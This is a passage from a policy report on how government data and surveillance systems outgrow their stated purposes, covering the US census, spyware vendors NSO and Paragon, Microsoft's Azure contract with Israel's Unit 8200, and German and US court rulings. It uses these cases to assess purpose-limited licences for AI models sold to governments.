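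The Census Bureau helped the army remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast by supplying counts of how many lived on each city block. These tables named nobody, so they arguably complied even with the old rule. In August 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found the evidence in archives and published it in 2007. When the bureau's director apologised in 2000 for its part in the internment, the bureau still maintained that it had released no names.

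The wartime power lapsed in 1947. In 1954 Congress put the confidentiality rule into Title 13 of the US Code. Under that title, an employee who discloses an individual's answers can now go to prison for up to five years. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that investigators could demand the copies of census forms that companies kept. Congress barred such demands the following year.

Other agencies have since tested the rule. In 1980 FBI agents brought a search warrant to the Census Bureau's office in Colorado Springs but did not get the completed questionnaires. In 2010 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Patriot Act, which widened the government's power to demand records after the September 2001 attacks, did not override census confidentiality. These episodes come close to meeting the standard for survival set out earlier, because an agency had a reason to want the data and a plausible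 legal means of getting it, and the restriction still applied.

Severe penalties were only one of several things that protected the census. The bureau has no policing use for the data and needs the public's trust to get honest answers, so it has its own reason to refuse requests. The rule is also easy to apply. No investigator may see an individual return, so employees do not have to judge whether an investigator's purpose is good enough. The penalties fall on the person who discloses the data, which avoids the problem of an analyst gaining from a breach while the agency bears the consequences. The statute was also explicit enough that in 2010 the government's own lawyers read it against the government's interest.

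These protections do not cover groups. In 2002 and 2003 the US Census Bureau gave customs officials tables showing where people of Arab ancestry lived, including one broken down by postal code. The bureau had compiled the tables from published figures and broke no law. It tightened its handling of such requests after a privacy group obtained the records in 2004. Similarly, a ban on using an AI model to monitor individuals might not stop an agency from asking the model to rank neighbourhoods.

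### Who broke a rule

The table sets out the five cases.

| System | Original purpose | Form of the limit | How use spread | Time until new use | Who exposed it | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac | Deciding which country examines an asylum claim | EU regulation | Legislators admitted the police as users | 12 years | The EU published its own proposals | No; widened in 2024 |
| Council surveillance | Preventing or detecting crime; preventing disorder | Statute, with approval by the council itself | Officials read "crime" broadly | Under 8 years | Poole told the family, which complained | Largely, by a 2012 law |
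| TraceTogether | Tracing Covid-19 contacts | Minister's promise | An older law already gave the police access | Under a year | A citizen's question, then an MP's | Partly; data deleted by 2024, except for one case |
| Border drones | Watching the border | Reported flight zone; no clear public ban on protest flights | Other agencies asked for flights | About 11 years | Flight trackers and reporters | No |
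| US census | Statistics | Statute | Congress suspended the rule in wartime | 13 years from the 1929 law | Archival researchers, decades later | Yes; strengthened from 1954 |

Only the Poole operation led to a ruling that officials had acted unlawfully. Legislators changed the rules before police searched Eurodac and before the Census Bureau released names. Singapore's police used a power they already had, so the government broke a promise but did not break the law. The drone flights may have broken an internal rule about distance from the border, but no court has ruled on them.

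An all-lawful-uses clause in an AI licence would have permitted most of what happened in these cases. A restriction with its own wording could have forbidden it, because a contract does not change when a legislature amends a statute. This is the main protection a purpose-bound licence could add to existing law. Such a licence would not have helped much in Poole, where the council read the word "crime" loosely, because a client can read a contract just as loosely.

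The EU changed Eurodac's purpose lawfully and openly. The Commission's 2009 proposal described police access as a change of the original purpose, and the EU argued about it for almost four years. Under Koops's definition, that is hardly function creep. Asylum seekers still ended up in a database that police can search, and they had no vote in the decision.

### What exposed cases cannot show

These cases are well known because something went wrong and somebody found out, so they do not show that most restrictions fail. They leave out databases that officials have used properly, which makes function creep look more common than it is. They also leave out misuse that has stayed secret, which has the opposite effect.

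A list of scandals can't show how often government systems outgrow their purpose, because very different rates can produce the same number of exposed cases. In a hypothetical example, five exposed cases would be expected if one in a thousand of 10,000 systems outgrew its purpose and half of those were discovered, or if half of 1,000 systems did and one in a hundred of those was discovered. Calculating a rate requires a full count of systems or uses, so audits of FBI searches and licence-plate readers are more informative on this point.

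The list is also poor evidence about causes. Councils approved their own surveillance, but that may not explain what happened in Poole, because many systems that kept to their original purpose may have worked the same way. The census allows a somewhat better comparison, because the same bureau operated under a suspended confidentiality rule and then under a strengthened one. But the breach happened during a world war, and the strengthened rule has been tested only outside one. Nobody knows whether Title 13 would survive a war on that scale, since Congress could quickly suspend it again.

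These cases also came to light through luck or visible traces. People on the ground can track drones, and a family can complain once a council admits to following it. Someone an agency had profiled with a language model would probably never find out. The closest parallel to a classified deployment is the census case, which was discovered in archives after 64 years.

### From databases and drones to models

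Agencies are tempted to find new uses for tools they already have, including AI models. Hustinx's objection to using fingerprints merely because governments had collected them applies equally to a model that an agency has paid for, cleared for secret work and trained its staff to use. Requests from neighbouring agencies and the habit of describing a new use in the words of an old one also carry over to AI models.

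A separate custodian is also valuable for AI models. eu-LISA can count police searches because it, rather than the police, runs the database, and the Census Bureau could refuse the FBI because it held the questionnaires. A vendor that hosts its own model is in a similar position but has less leverage, because it depends on its client for revenue, while neither eu-LISA nor the bureau depends on the police for theirs. When the client controls the deployment, there is no separate custodian unless the agency creates one internally.

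Deletion applies less well to AI models. Once Singapore had destroyed its contact records, no official could misuse them, and nobody could collect the same records again. If a vendor withdraws a model, the client can license another one and continue. No vendor set the limits on any of the five systems, so these cases don't show whether a company can hold a government to its terms, and commercial spyware is a closer precedent for that question.

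The largest difference is probably speed. Police access to Eurodac required two rounds of proposals, a vote and a new legal gateway, and the privacy watchdog had something to object to at every stage. An agency can put an AI model to a new use in minutes by writing a new prompt, without a formal proposal that a watchdog could challenge.

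## What happened when vendors licensed surveillance tools for narrow uses

Some companies have sold governments surveillance tools, or the computing power behind them, while forbidding certain uses. The best-documented cases involve NSO Group and Paragon, which make spyware, and Microsoft, which rents out cloud storage and computing. Thomson Reuters, which sells data to US immigration authorities, has a harder problem because its client's ordinary work includes monitoring people inside the United States.

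### Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. NSO says it licenses Pegasus only to government agencies, and only for use against terrorism and serious crime. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* sets out what the company can do if a customer targets someone outside the "prescribed target scope", up to ending the customer's access.

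Customers have still used Pegasus on journalists and activists. In February 2025 Amnesty International documented its use against two Serbian journalists. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, this was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented Pegasus attacks on civil society in Serbia. Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, quotes its researcher John Scott-Railton calling the tool an "unbearable temptation for abuse" in *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025).

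NSO says it does cut customers off, according to TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*. The company reported that it suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023 and lost $57 million in revenue as a result. For 2024, it reported three investigations. It dropped one customer and required another to take human rights training, accept monitoring and answer more questions about how it used the system. NSO gave no information about the third case.

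Outsiders can't check these figures because NSO named none of the customers. If they are accurate, NSO gave up an average of $9.5 million for each customer it suspended or dropped in 2022 and 2023, which is more than a token penalty. But three investigations in a year is not many for a product with Pegasus's record. NSO also imposed monitoring as a remedy, which suggests that it does not normally watch what its customers do. A vendor that doesn't monitor its customers has to wait for victims or researchers to report misuse.

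WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 of its users with Pegasus. In late 2024, a federal court in California ruled that NSO had broken anti-hacking laws and breached its contract with WhatsApp. According to EPIC's *NSO Group liable under CFAA for hacking WhatsApp servers*, the court also sanctioned NSO for withholding evidence despite an order to produce it. A jury awarded WhatsApp more than $167 million in May 2025.

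Judge Phyllis Hamilton then cut the award to about $4.4 million, finding the punitive part excessive. She also issued a permanent injunction that bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, collecting data from the service or developing software that interacts with it unless WhatsApp consents (Bloomberg Law, *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking*, 2025). NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. Hamilton refused in December 2025 to suspend the injunction. NSO's appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, when the press freedom group CPJ and ten other organisations asked the court to keep the injunction in place (CPJ, 2026).

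WhatsApp sued NSO over the use of WhatsApp's servers and the breach of its terms of service, so the case did not test NSO's licence. No government had to pay or explain whom it had targeted. The reduced award is less than half of what NSO says it lost, on average, for each customer it cut off. The injunction is a much bigger threat to the company, but it applies whoever the target is, so even an agency that uses Pegasus against terrorists loses WhatsApp as a way into their phones.

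WhatsApp could identify the targets because the attacks passed through its servers. Profiling people with a language model would leave no such trace.

### Paragon and Italy

The spyware vendor Paragon marketed itself as more responsible than its predecessors. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that they had been targeted with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, the director of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of the migrant rescue group Mediterranea. By 6 February Paragon had suspended and then ended its contract with Italy, according to an anonymous source cited in LaPresse's *Spyware, media* (2025).

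Italy disputes this account. Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing* reported that, according to Italian intelligence sources, the two sides had agreed on 14 February to suspend the use of Graphite. Paragon said it ended the contracts because Italy turned down its offer to help determine whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato. Paragon was the first spyware maker to publicly acknowledge ending a government contract over abuse, according to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*.

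Records that could have settled the matter probably existed. COPASIR, Italy's parliamentary committee on the intelligence services, found that Graphite requires operators to log in with a username and password and records every operation in an acquisition log and an audit register. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) explains that the agencies keep these records but cannot delete them without the vendor's involvement. Paragon had built a fairly good audit trail but left it with the client. When the company asked to inspect the records, Italian officials refused because they considered the inspection "invasive, unverifiable in terms of scope, results and methodology".

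That answer was self-serving but not absurd, because a foreign company reading the logs would have learned whom Italy's intelligence services were watching. Few governments would agree to that after a scandal had begun. A vendor that wants to read the logs would need to obtain that right before the sale, or name an inspector the client also trusts.

COPASIR searched the agencies' databases itself. It confirmed that the government had used Graphite against Casarini and a fellow activist, Giuseppe Caccia. The Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* had reported forensic traces on both men's phones. The committee did not find Cancellato's number. Osservatorio Nessuno questioned whether the committee had simply trusted what the software's interface displayed. Prosecutors later confirmed that someone had targeted a journalist as well as activists, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's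 *Italy*, while the government continued to deny hacking Cancellato.

Paragon lost Italy as a client but had others. By June 2025 it had a contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, according to TechCrunch's *Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy over government’s refusal to investigate*. Most of ICE's targets are inside the United States, so a limit on its use of Graphite would have to depend on who the targets are or what ICE suspects them of. Paragon could not easily check either without seeing ICE's case files. If ICE misused the tool, Paragon would probably hear of it from WhatsApp or a victim, as it did in Italy.

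### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is Israel's military signals intelligence unit, roughly the equivalent of the US National Security Agency. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed that it was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Their joint investigation, published in +972 Magazine as *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

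The unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to track everyone. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for giving the unit a separate area within Azure, according to the investigation. Engineers from both organisations then worked together daily to build it, and the unit's staff described their goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the leaked documents do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

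The uses of the recordings also spread. Several sources said that the system had saved Israeli lives by helping prevent attacks. Three said that officers had used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the recordings for an excuse. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) describes reports that the military used Azure not just for storage but also to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then compare with the output of its AI targeting systems.

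Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. This case is the most useful of the four precedents because the terms, like most AI licences, attach a short list of forbidden uses to a general-purpose product. The parallel with a ban on domestic monitoring is imperfect, since the people under surveillance lived in Gaza and the West Bank.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. The company said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of server space for audio files, and added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

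Some of the people best placed to notice had ties to the client. Several Microsoft employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists, and the company's later inquiry examined their "conflicting loyalties", according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. AI vendors that rely on staff with security clearances to oversee a deployment, as OpenAI says it does, could face the same problem, because people with clearances often come from the agencies they would be overseeing.

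Microsoft had already looked into its Israeli contracts once. In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff, assessed documents and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

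The review missed the recordings for a reason separate from these two limitations. They were on Microsoft's own servers, but Microsoft had promised not to open customers' content in this type of investigation. It kept that promise in its second review, which began after the newspapers' revelations. The law firm Covington & Burling conducted that review using Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, such as the ministry's consumption of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft could therefore detect the misuse from its own records once someone had told it what to look for.

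On 25 September 2025, 50 days after the newspapers published, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". Microsoft continued the rest of its business with the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists software, cloud services and AI services "including language translation" among what it still provides.

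Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of publication and before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this. Emanuel Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, in the Times of Israel, reports that military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing. Officials would have reason to play down the damage, but nobody has produced evidence that the surveillance stopped.

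The move also made the recordings harder for European regulators to obtain. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained about them to Ireland's data protection authority, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. Unlike Covington, a regulator could have demanded to see the content, but only while it was still on the server.

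Investigators from Microsoft's headquarters then examined use by other military units and whether the Israeli subsidiary had been open about it. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 along with several managers responsible for governance, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft's final summary does not mention the departures, but it promises closer review of national security deals before signing and an anonymous channel for employees who suspect misuse. The channel may matter more, because employees had been in a position to know about the recordings for more than three years before a journalist told the company's lawyers.

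### Thomson Reuters and immigration enforcement

In September 2026 ICE awarded a $125 million contract to Thomson Reuters Special Services, a subsidiary of the company that owns the Reuters news agency. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the service will let ICE monitor a million people and try to identify criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. ICE had asked potential suppliers about data including court and property records, social media posts, international travel and location data, and the contractor's own databases.

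Thomson Reuters has previously described its work for ICE as support for criminal investigations and cases involving national security or public safety. This description would be a weak use restriction, because "public safety" can cover most of what an immigration agency does and a company's description of its work does not bind its client. The description is also hard to reconcile with the new contract, since a million people under continuous monitoring can hardly all be criminal suspects.

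ICE had been buying this kind of monitoring for years. From September 2020 to March 2025, CACI, a defence technology company, provided a "continuous monitoring and alert service" for which ICE committed about $106 million. That service also had to cover a million people, and ICE wanted to share the results with partners, including some outside the United States. When ICE began looking for a successor in 2025, most of its requirements matched those in the old contract. ICE bought the system for domestic monitoring and published its plans, so this is not function creep in Koops's sense. If CACI had quit in protest, ICE would presumably have looked for another supplier sooner.

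Thomson Reuters might have had some power to bargain for strict limits, because it was the only bidder. More than 50 companies responded to ICE's initial inquiry, but ICE then changed its requirements in ways that left only Thomson Reuters in the running. However, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, is also the vendor's highest-paying federal customer, having spent $71.7 million, of which ICE accounts for $61.1 million. The department declined to tell Wilkinson what would prevent misuse of the new system, saying it would not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods".

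### Does termination deter anyone?

The table compares the four vendors.

| Vendor and client | Who exposed the misuse | What the vendor could do | Time from exposure to cut-off | What happened to the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO and unnamed governments | Amnesty, WhatsApp and other outsiders, in the public cases | End access | Not public | Not public |
| Paragon and Italy | WhatsApp | End the contract, but not read the logs | Weeks at most, by Paragon's account | Italy stopped using Graphite |
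| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Journalists with leaked documents | Disable services; it chose not to read content | 50 days | Data reportedly moved before the cut-off |
| Thomson Reuters and ICE | Not applicable: ICE bought the service for monitoring | Refuse to bid or renew | No cut-off | Continued after a change of supplier |

After the WhatsApp verdict, Amnesty International's *Global* (2025) was confident that it would deter spyware companies, their investors and their government customers, but the judge later cut the award by about 97 percent. In *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025), the legal scholar Yotam Berger argues more broadly that a company that can switch off the infrastructure may be the only outsider able to stop a surveillance programme. Berger's reasons are that courts tend to defer to security agencies and that the agencies' internal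 watchdogs are unreliable, especially after a failure like Israel's on 7 October 2023, when pressure to expand surveillance is strong.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, thinks such interventions come too late. EFF's *Google and Amazon* points out that Microsoft acted only after a public leak, and calls waiting for definitive proof "willful blindness". EFF wants cloud companies to commit to suspending services when there is a credible risk of serious harm.

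The record mostly supports EFF. Microsoft enforced its rule after outsiders detected the breach, so the weak points in deterrence were detection and the size of the sanction. Unit 8200 had used Azure for about three years by then, and it lost a storage provider. One source said that buying its own servers would have been significantly cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, although others said that the military could not have stored so much alone. Italy may have lost more, because it had to give up Graphite, the surveillance tool itself.

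The threat of termination influences governments partly by changing where they buy. Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, bars the companies from suspending service even if Israel violates their terms, according to leaked documents described in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Israeli officials had anticipated the kind of pressure Microsoft later faced and negotiated terms to guard against it. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Google and Amazon in the preceding months. Some of that migration would have happened anyway because the finance ministry had been pushing for it. Berger warns that if vendors pull out more often, security agencies may avoid depending on private companies, especially foreign ones.

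How much a termination hurts the client depends on how easily the client can replace the product. Cloud storage is easy to replace, while an advanced language model is harder because few companies make one. Even so, the US government had other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic. The people under surveillance benefit from a termination only if the next supplier has the same restriction, or if changing suppliers is slow and expensive.

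If Microsoft had frozen the unit's storage on the day the newspapers published their report, instead of 50 days later, the recordings might still have been in the Netherlands when investigators and regulators began asking about them. But Microsoft would have had to act against a military client in wartime based on a newspaper report, three months after its own review had found nothing wrong.

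## How courts have enforced purpose limits on governments

A court can order an agency to stop using information it already holds, which a vendor cannot do by withdrawing its product. German and US courts have given such orders to police, personnel and tax authorities in the past ten years. The courts were enforcing constitutions and statutes, not licences, so their rulings indicate how much protection residents would have under a licence that allowed all lawful uses.

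### The rules in Europe

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bans reuse that is incompatible with those purposes. Von Grafenstein (2018) pointed out in *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws* that how much this restrains an organisation depends on how precisely it must state its purpose and on what counts as compatible.

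Article 6(4) lists five things to weigh when judging compatibility:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the organisation collected the data
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could do to the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption

A council that holds addresses for rubbish collection could probably use them to announce a new timetable, but could hardly use them to look for people who have overstayed their visas, because that purpose is unrelated to rubbish collection and the consequences could be severe.

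But the organisation can skip this test if the person consents, or if a law permits the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect something like public security. Unlike a company, a government can often pass such a law for itself.

Police and prosecutors follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 4 repeats the ban on incompatible purposes but lets an authority reuse data for a different law enforcement purpose if the law authorises the reuse and it is necessary and proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in a 2022 Bulgarian case. Prosecutors had recorded a man's data while treating him as the victim of an offence, then used it to prosecute him. The court held that prosecution was a new purpose, but that the prosecutors could reuse the data for it if they met those two conditions.

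Neither law covers national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. The AI Act also does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A foreign intelligence agency that licenses a model to translate intercepts therefore falls outside all three laws.

The AI Act excludes systems built for national security, but according to its preamble, such a system comes under the Act once someone uses it for law enforcement or another civilian purpose, even temporarily. Police who used an intelligence agency's model would then have duties that the agency did not. Police data-analysis tools usually count as high-risk systems under the Act, according to Pfeffer (2026) in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*. But the EU has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital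 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. To enforce those duties, a regulator would also first have to learn that the police were using the agency's model.

Intelligence agencies must still respect national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights, neither of which exempts national security. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, on complaints first made in 2013, that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards.

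### Could the police have collected it again?

Germany's constitution gives people a right to "informational self-determination", meaning control over what others do with their data. The Federal Constitutional Court has used this right to build the most developed purpose test in Europe.

In 2009 the German parliament let the Federal Criminal Police Office bug homes, hack computers and tap phones to prevent international terrorism. Several people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in April 2016 that the powers were acceptable in principle but that many of the details were not. Its press release, *Constitutional complaints against investigatory powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office* (2016), sets out two situations.

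In the first, the same authority reuses the data for the same task, to protect the same legal interests and fight the same kinds of crime. This is generally allowed, and officers can treat the data as a lead in a different investigation without new evidence of danger.

In the second, the purpose changes, and the court asks whether the constitution would let the state collect the data afresh for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means. It calls this a "hypothetical recollection". If the police tap a phone to prevent a bombing and hear about a planned kidnapping, they can pass that on, because they could have tapped a phone to prevent a kidnapping. If they hear someone admit to a minor benefit fraud, they can't pass it on, because tapping a phone to investigate minor benefit fraud isn't allowed.

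The test is lenient in one respect, because the authority receiving the data doesn't have to show an identifiable danger again, only a specific basis for further investigation. The court made an exception for data from bugged homes and hacked computers, which must meet the full original standard each time.

This test replaced an older one that asked whether the new purpose was "incompatible" with the old (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016). The new test is easier to apply because lawyers can look up which crimes justify a wiretap, whereas they can easily disagree about whether profiling is compatible with translation. A licence could similarly forbid an agency to use a model on intercepted calls for any purpose that would not have justified the interception. That would not settle every case, but the agency's lawyers would have less room to redefine the purpose.

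The ruling struck down rules that had let the office share data too freely with other police forces and the intelligence services. The court also required regular audits, records detailed enough for an outsider to review, and reports to parliament. It left most of the defective provisions in force, with conditions, until 30 June 2018.

Justice Eichberger dissented because he thought the majority relied too heavily on its own weighing of privacy against security, when parliament was entitled to judge how serious the terrorist danger was. His objection is reasonable given how detailed the court's rules are, but few other bodies in Germany could have made parliament revisit the subject.

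Parliament rewrote the law in 2017 to comply with the ruling. Fifteen years after parliament created the powers, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) partly upheld a new complaint against the rewritten law. One of the provisions it faulted allowed covert surveillance of people who were not suspects themselves but had some link to one.

The Federal Constitutional Court applied the same test to intelligence services in *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), which concerned a database they share with the police. It held that any exchange of data between the two must pass the recollection test, and that mining the database for new connections is a more serious intrusion than looking up an entry. A German intelligence agency would face both problems if it gave the police access to a language model that could read intercepts.

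### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

According to *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026), Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, Palantir's data-analysis program, and in 2018 it passed a law authorising the police to use it. The state's version, hessenDATA, combined police databases with material such as tapped calls and the contents of seized phones. GFF, a civil rights group that helped bring the case, said in *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse* that sharing an address or a football club with a suspect could be enough for the software to link a bystander to that suspect.

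On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against two nearly identical state laws in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Police in Hesse used the data analysis software thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its law.

The court treated analysis as an intrusion separate from collection. Even if police lawfully hold every record in a database and an officer is entitled to read each one, software that combines them can produce a new, nearly complete profile of a person. The court concluded that purpose limitation alone might not be enough, because an agency could respect the purpose of every record and still learn far too much.

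The court therefore tied the required justification to what the software was allowed to do. If a law sets no limits on the data or the methods, police may use the software only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. Purpose limitation alone may be enough if the law limits both so tightly that officers learn no more than they could have worked out slowly by hand. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set almost no limits and allowed analysis before any such danger existed.

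Hesse's officials had insisted that they were not using AI. The court considered this irrelevant because the laws' wording allowed self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person was. It judged the laws by what they permitted rather than what the software could do at the time. The same approach would suit AI contracts, since a vendor can upgrade a model many times during a single licence.

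During the hearing, the judges had also asked how officers could respect purpose limits when nothing in the system marked where data came from. Language models raise the same practical problem. If an agency loads translated intercepts, visa files and purchased location data into one system without labels, nobody can apply the recollection test to the answers.

Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023, but only if officers suspected that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger life or the state. They had to explain each use in writing and could not include data from wiretaps, undercover agents or similarly intrusive sources.

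These conditions were strict, but the ruling did not reduce the number of police forces with such software. It probably increased it, because governments could learn from the ruling how to write a law that might be upheld. Bavaria's interior minister said on the day of the judgment that the state would draft a legal basis for its own system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws, and Bäuerle describes a wave of similar legislation in other states and at federal level. Bäuerle notes that the court had also demanded changes, instead of rejecting the tool entirely, in almost three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies' use of information.

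Critics doubt that the repairs are adequate. The court had shown legislators in detail how to make analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting which data goes in. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of this guidance. Police in several states now use automated analysis, and the federal government wants it for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the federal police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the federal bills do nothing to stop officers from searching far more data than they need.

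In June 2024, Singelnstein filed a new constitutional complaint against Hesse's rewritten section (Singelnstein, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, 2024). A year later, the Greens in Hesse's parliament asked the state's own constitutional court to review it (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen im Hessischen Landtag, *Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025). By September 2026, complaints were pending against two of the new German laws. At a hearing in the state parliament, one speaker listed four earlier security laws that legislators had repaired and the court had then rejected again, including the rules for the counter-terrorism database and for licence-plate readers (Hessischer Landtag, 2025).

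### The rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its main limit on how federal agencies share personal records is the Privacy Act of 1974, which grew out of a government committee's worries about computer databases. *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (Salvaggio, 2025) recounts that the committee feared both intruders and "authorized" access for "unauthorized" purposes.

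The Act bars an agency from disclosing a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent, but it makes exceptions. Staff of the same agency may see a record if they need it for their work. A law enforcement agency may obtain a record if its head asks in writing and specifies the record and the purpose.

The exception for a "routine use" is the broadest. It covers any use "compatible with the purpose" for which the agency collected the record, if the agency has announced the use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The agency writes these announcements itself, and many allow it to share records with the police when the records suggest that someone has broken a law. Courts can reject a routine use as incompatible. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that a naval investigator could not rely on this exception to send a reservist's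 file to the man's civilian employer, because compatibility requires a real similarity between the two purposes.

Other features of the Act also limit its protection against AI surveillance. It protects only citizens and permanent residents. It covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier, so an agency might argue that it does not apply when a model searches free text by description. People can win damages only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and they can prove actual harm, which the Supreme Court takes to mean financial loss. The Act also does not expressly let courts stop unlawful sharing, so plaintiffs who want a court order usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

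### DOGE and the Social Security records

These rules had their largest test in 2025, after President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit associated with Elon Musk and meant to modernise government and cut spending. Its staff asked many agencies for access to their databases.

Unions and a retirees' group sued to keep DOGE out of Social Security Administration data, which includes the Social Security numbers, earnings and some medical records of nearly everyone in the country. Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland blocked DOGE's access to most of this data on 20 March 2025, a month after the plaintiffs filed, and extended the block in April. The appeals court refused to lift it. The Supreme Court lifted it on 6 June, after 11 weeks, letting DOGE's team use the records while the case continued.

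In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told Hollander, disclosing among other things that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved. Hollander later allowed the plaintiffs to investigate whether DOGE had ignored her orders, and she refused to change course when the government objected, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. The case now concerns both whether DOGE was entitled to the data and whether it obeyed Hollander's ruling that it was not.

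Other courts split on whether to block DOGE's access to government data. Salvaggio reports that in March 2025 a judge in Washington refused to keep DOGE out of Treasury data because an increased risk of a leak was not enough to justify an order. In June 2025 a New York judge, Denise Cote, ordered a halt to DOGE's access to the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. She gave a final ruling on the law on 20 October 2026, about 20 months after the suit began.

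Trujillo (2026) explains in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that the office had broken the Privacy Act's rules on sharing records between agencies and keeping them secure. Trujillo works for EFF, which helped represent the plaintiffs. The government had said that DOGE needed access to modernise the office's systems. Cote found nothing in the record to show that this was why the office had given about 20 people such broad access so quickly. Like the tribunal in the Poole case, Cote compared the stated purpose with what officials had done.

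By then many of DOGE's staff had left the government, and the office had withdrawn their access. The plaintiffs still want the court to order any copies deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. A separate suit in Washington over federal employees' data may go ahead as a proposed class action, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

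### Tax records and immigration enforcement

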